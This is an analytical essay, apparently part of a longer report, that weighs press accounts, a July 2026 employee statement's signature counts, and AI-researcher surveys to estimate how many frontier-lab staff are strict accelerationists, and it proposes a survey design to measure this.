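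OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, as the attack on Hugging Face had shown. A lab that keeps its best model to itself can also use it to build the next one, while competitors and the public fall further behind. Verdon's fear of a single dominant AI applies at least as much to that arrangement as to a speed limit on every lab.

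## By the end of 2026: how many lab employees hold accelerationist views

Two anonymous accounts give opposite impressions of what OpenAI's staff think. In December 2023, The Free Press reported an unnamed source's claim that almost all the employees who threatened to quit over Sam Altman's dismissal were "of the e/acc mindset". In November 2026, Axios's sources said many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' strongest models were unsafe to release. Both accounts could be accurate, since people change their minds, but neither included a count.

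A strict accelerationist wants AI to progress faster than it does now and would oppose a speed limit even if it applied equally to every lab. Someone who favors fast progress but would accept such a limit, as Altman seemed to by December 2026, does not count.

The best evidence would be a confidential poll asking a random sample of staff whether they hold both views. No frontier lab appears to have published such a poll, and no outsider appears to have run one. Claims about staff opinion therefore rely on weaker evidence, some of it much weaker than the rest.

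### A claim, a logo and some donations

The Free Press did not say whether its source worked at OpenAI, or how one person could know the private views of several hundred others. The article also said 770 employees had threatened to quit, but that was the company's whole staff, and 747 had signed the letter. To support its source's claim, the article quoted Justin Murphy, a writer and self-described accelerationist, who said Altman had been "pretty aggressive" in filtering out people who were not aligned with him. If Murphy was right, this filtering would have left a staff loyal to Altman, who did not call himself e/acc.

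Even if the claim were correct, it would be weak evidence about OpenAI now. By July 2026, 10,473 people listed the company as their employer on LinkedIn. If all 770 employees from 2023 had stayed and kept their opinions, they would make up about 7% of that total.

The same article contains a small but better piece of evidence, a deliberate contribution to the movement by a named person. It reports that Will DePue, who worked at OpenAI, designed the e/acc logo, an exponential curve. Profile labels and posts are the same kind of evidence, since they come only from people who chose to speak up. A fall in the number of "e/acc" labels would also be hard to interpret, since labels go out of fashion faster than opinions do.

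Donating to a political group takes more commitment than adopting a label, but donations give a mixed picture, because opponents of regulation gave more money while supporters of safeguards had more donors. Greg Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future, which opposes regulation, more than a hundred times as much as seven OpenAI employees gave Guardrails Alliance, which favours safeguards. Neither count covers even 0.1% of the staff. American law also bars foreigners without permanent residence from giving, and the labs employ a great many of them.

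### The signatures of July 2026

Far more people signed the July 2026 statement, which asked the US government for tools to pace AI. On the evening it appeared, the researcher Andrew Trask divided each lab's number of signers by its headcount on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces his figures. The last column, added here, gives the share who did not sign.

| Lab | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Signed | Did not sign |
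|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 90.2% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 95.8% |

These shares are rough. A copy of the public list of signers saved that evening includes people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, so DeepMind's own share was below 1.9%. The list also grew, from 1,134 names in that copy to the 1,324 that Willison later quoted. If every lab's count grew in proportion, Anthropic's share reached about 11% and OpenAI's about 3.7%.

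At most six people from SpaceXAI signed. Of the 1,134 names on the saved list, 1,116 are listed under Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and 12 of the other 18 came from smaller companies, Microsoft or Amazon. SpaceXAI's staff may be keener on speed than others, may have had fewer friends among the organisers, or may have feared their employer. Elon Musk's opinion does not explain the gap well, because he had signed the pause letter of 2023 and backed Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace seven weeks later.

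Dividing by the whole staff also hides the views of researchers, whose opinion matters most for the pace of research. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated in August that the company had more than 1,000 researchers. If it had exactly 1,000, and all 350 OpenAI signers were researchers, 35% of its researchers signed. But the signers included a labour economist and people who work with customers. If only half were researchers, the share falls to 17.5%, or to about 9% if the company had 2,000 researchers. A fair estimate is therefore between a tenth and a third, though it depends on Shavit's round number.

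### What a signature says about its signer

The signatories held very different views, and seventy left public comments on the site. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, also signed. By contrast, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Joseph Krisciunas, also at OpenAI, called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he was wary of both regulatory capture and governments with powerful technology.

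David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that many signers were probably acting on "a general sense of uneasiness". People can feel uneasy about AI and still have great hopes for it, so signing does not show that someone is a pessimist.

Signing is better evidence that the signer is not a strict accelerationist, since someone who opposes every measure to slow AI has little reason to ask the government to design one. But it is not proof, because a committed accelerationist could sign for the same reason as Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google. He signed although he thought an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, because he thought governments should be prepared if they are going to try it.

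The views of people who did not sign are much harder to infer. Some presumably oppose any slowdown. Others never saw the statement, avoid petitions, or work in sales and have no settled view. Some may have agreed with Nate Soares that the wording was too weak. Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signers (267) withheld their names even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text, so some of their colleagues probably preferred not to sign at all.

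So the last column of the table gives only an upper limit. If no signer was a strict accelerationist, strict accelerationists could make up anywhere from none to 96.7% of OpenAI's staff. Both the anonymous source's 2023 claim of "almost all" and the opposite claim would fit within that range.

Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. Signing was easier at Anthropic because its chief executive had signed, but a real difference in opinion is the most likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

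But signing rates depend heavily on what is at stake and who is collecting signatures. In November 2023, when OpenAI's survival seemed to be in doubt, 97% of its staff signed a letter. The difference between that rate and the 3.3% in 2026 doesn't measure how much staff interest in the company's future changed.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

A survey can avoid some of these problems because it also records the views of people who would never sign anything. The most useful question about speed comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They asked some respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future".

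| Preferred rate of progress | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more people wanted faster progress (39%) than slower (35%), and most wanted no large change in either direction. The question told people to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry about losing to a rival.

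Optimism was also a poor predictor of views on speed in the survey. Of the respondents, 68% thought that AI better than people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, but only 39% wanted faster progress. So at least about 29% were optimists who did not want to speed up.

The 16% who chose "much faster" are the closest any survey comes to a count of accelerationists. Nobody asked them whether they would oppose a binding limit, so strict accelerationists are probably fewer. The answers are also three years old, and AI progress has sped up since. Someone who wanted "somewhat faster" progress in 2023 may now be content with the current speed or alarmed by it.

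O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more bluntly whether people agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". In June and July 2024, they emailed nearly 100,000 researchers who had written AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 replies. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 29% agreed and about 40% disagreed, so roughly 31% did neither.

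That wording is closer to e/acc's own, but it is a less precise measure of accelerationist belief. Some people may agree because they take "as quickly as possible" to mean "as quickly as we can without cutting corners", or only because of China. Neither group is accelerationist in any strict sense, so the 29% probably overstates the share, though the wording is also strong enough to put off some people who would like things to go a bit faster.

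The survey had an open question about the one thing that worried people most about AI. Of 3,718 answers, 1.6% (about 60) were mainly about the speed of development and 1.0% (about 37) were mainly about progress stalling. Few respondents in 2024 were therefore worried mainly about pace in either direction. Misuse, misinformation and jobs all came up far more often, and only 3.4% named existential risk.

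In the paper's comparison with the British public, 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public, and 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28%. The researchers were more optimistic than the public, but the 2023 survey showed that optimism is a poor guide to how fast researchers want AI to develop.

O'Donovan's team criticised the 2023 survey because it came from an organisation concerned with existential risk and treated researchers as forecasters. This objection is fair for the survey's extinction estimates, but it applies less to the question about speed, which asked people what they would like rather than what they expected.

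### How much of this applies to the labs

Neither survey was designed to measure opinion inside frontier labs. Both recruited people who had published papers, but many lab employees publish nothing because they build products or their employer keeps its research secret. In the 2024 survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The other 23%, about 980 people, worked in industry or government, and only some of them can have worked at frontier labs.

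In the 2023 survey, 15% of the people invited took part, and industry researchers' share of respondents was 61% of their share of non-respondents. This probably had little effect on the overall result. Suppose industry researchers made up 25% of non-respondents and about 15% of respondents, and that 60% of them wanted faster progress, compared with 35% of everyone else. The survey would then have found that 39% wanted faster progress, when the true figure was 41%. But an average over the whole field would not show the 60% figure for industry, which is the more relevant one for the labs.

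Survey results for the whole field can be adjusted to estimate views at the labs, but the adjustments conflict. In the 2024 survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to want AI as quickly as possible. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's first report, described a sense of inevitability across the field, which is surely at least as strong at companies founded to build AGI. That suggests accelerationists are more common in the labs than in the field. But researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of others). Belief in AGI seems to push some people towards speed and others towards caution, and no survey shows which group is larger at a lab.

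Studies based on interviews with lab staff have had very small samples. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier labs and four had left them. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than lab researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

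This is useful evidence that people close to the work took the danger seriously a year before the July statement, but not of their preferred speed, which the study was not about. The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through recommendations and contacts from a training programme in AI safety, so people who worry about risk were probably over-represented. Seven people are also too few to give a reliable percentage. If three out of seven randomly chosen employees were accelerationists, the true share could plausibly be anything from 10% to 82%.

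Newer data may exist. In the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Grace replied in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 round "should be out soon", but they do not appear to have come out. Even so, that round would predate the attack on Hugging Face and the calls for a slower pace, the events most likely to have changed minds at the labs.

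The evidence at the end of 2026 doesn't support any range for the share of lab staff who are accelerationists. Surveys of the wider field suggest they are more likely a minority than a majority, because only 16% of respondents wanted much faster progress in 2023, and some of those would accept a common limit. But nobody has measured how strongly the labs attract people who favor speed, or how many of those people have since changed their minds, so applying the survey results to the labs involves guesswork.

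### A survey that would settle it

The survey would be fairly easy to design. An outside body would draw a random sample from each lab's staff directory, including people in sales and operations, and report researchers' answers separately. The survey would start with the 2023 question about the preferred pace of AI progress, because repeating its wording would show how opinion has changed. It should ask separately about research, data centres and product releases.

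Respondents would then answer two questions about limits. The first is whether they would support a cap on the speed of AI development if inspectors could verify that every lab in the world, including those in China, obeyed it. The second is whether they would support the same cap if it bound only American labs. People who support only the first cap are worried about China. Those who want faster progress and reject both caps are strict accelerationists.

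A high response rate matters more than a large sample. If 400 randomly chosen staff were surveyed and all of them replied, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. But if 1,000 were surveyed, 400 replied, and 30% of those were accelerationists, the true share among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 12% to 72%, because the other 600 could hold any view. If 800 replied with the same result, the range would shrink to 24% to 44%.

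Staff will also reply honestly only if they feel safe. Social scientists have a good method for this, in which each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A manager who sees a "yes" learns almost nothing about that person, but the true share can still be estimated for the group. About half the sample will say yes because of the coin, so if 60% say yes, the other 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, and the true share is about 20%. The method makes the estimate less precise, roughly doubling the margin of error on 400 replies to ten points.

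The evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit in September 2026 would be well suited to run such a survey, because they will have access to staff without reporting to the managers who set release dates. They could repeat it every six months to see whether an accident, a share sale or a new model had changed opinion.

If a lab's researchers could pledge to stop work on the condition that, say, half of them signed, the signatures would show how many would act on their fears if they did not have to act alone. But an employee might refuse to sign because of a mortgage or a visa, so the number of refusals would not show how many accelerationists the lab employs.
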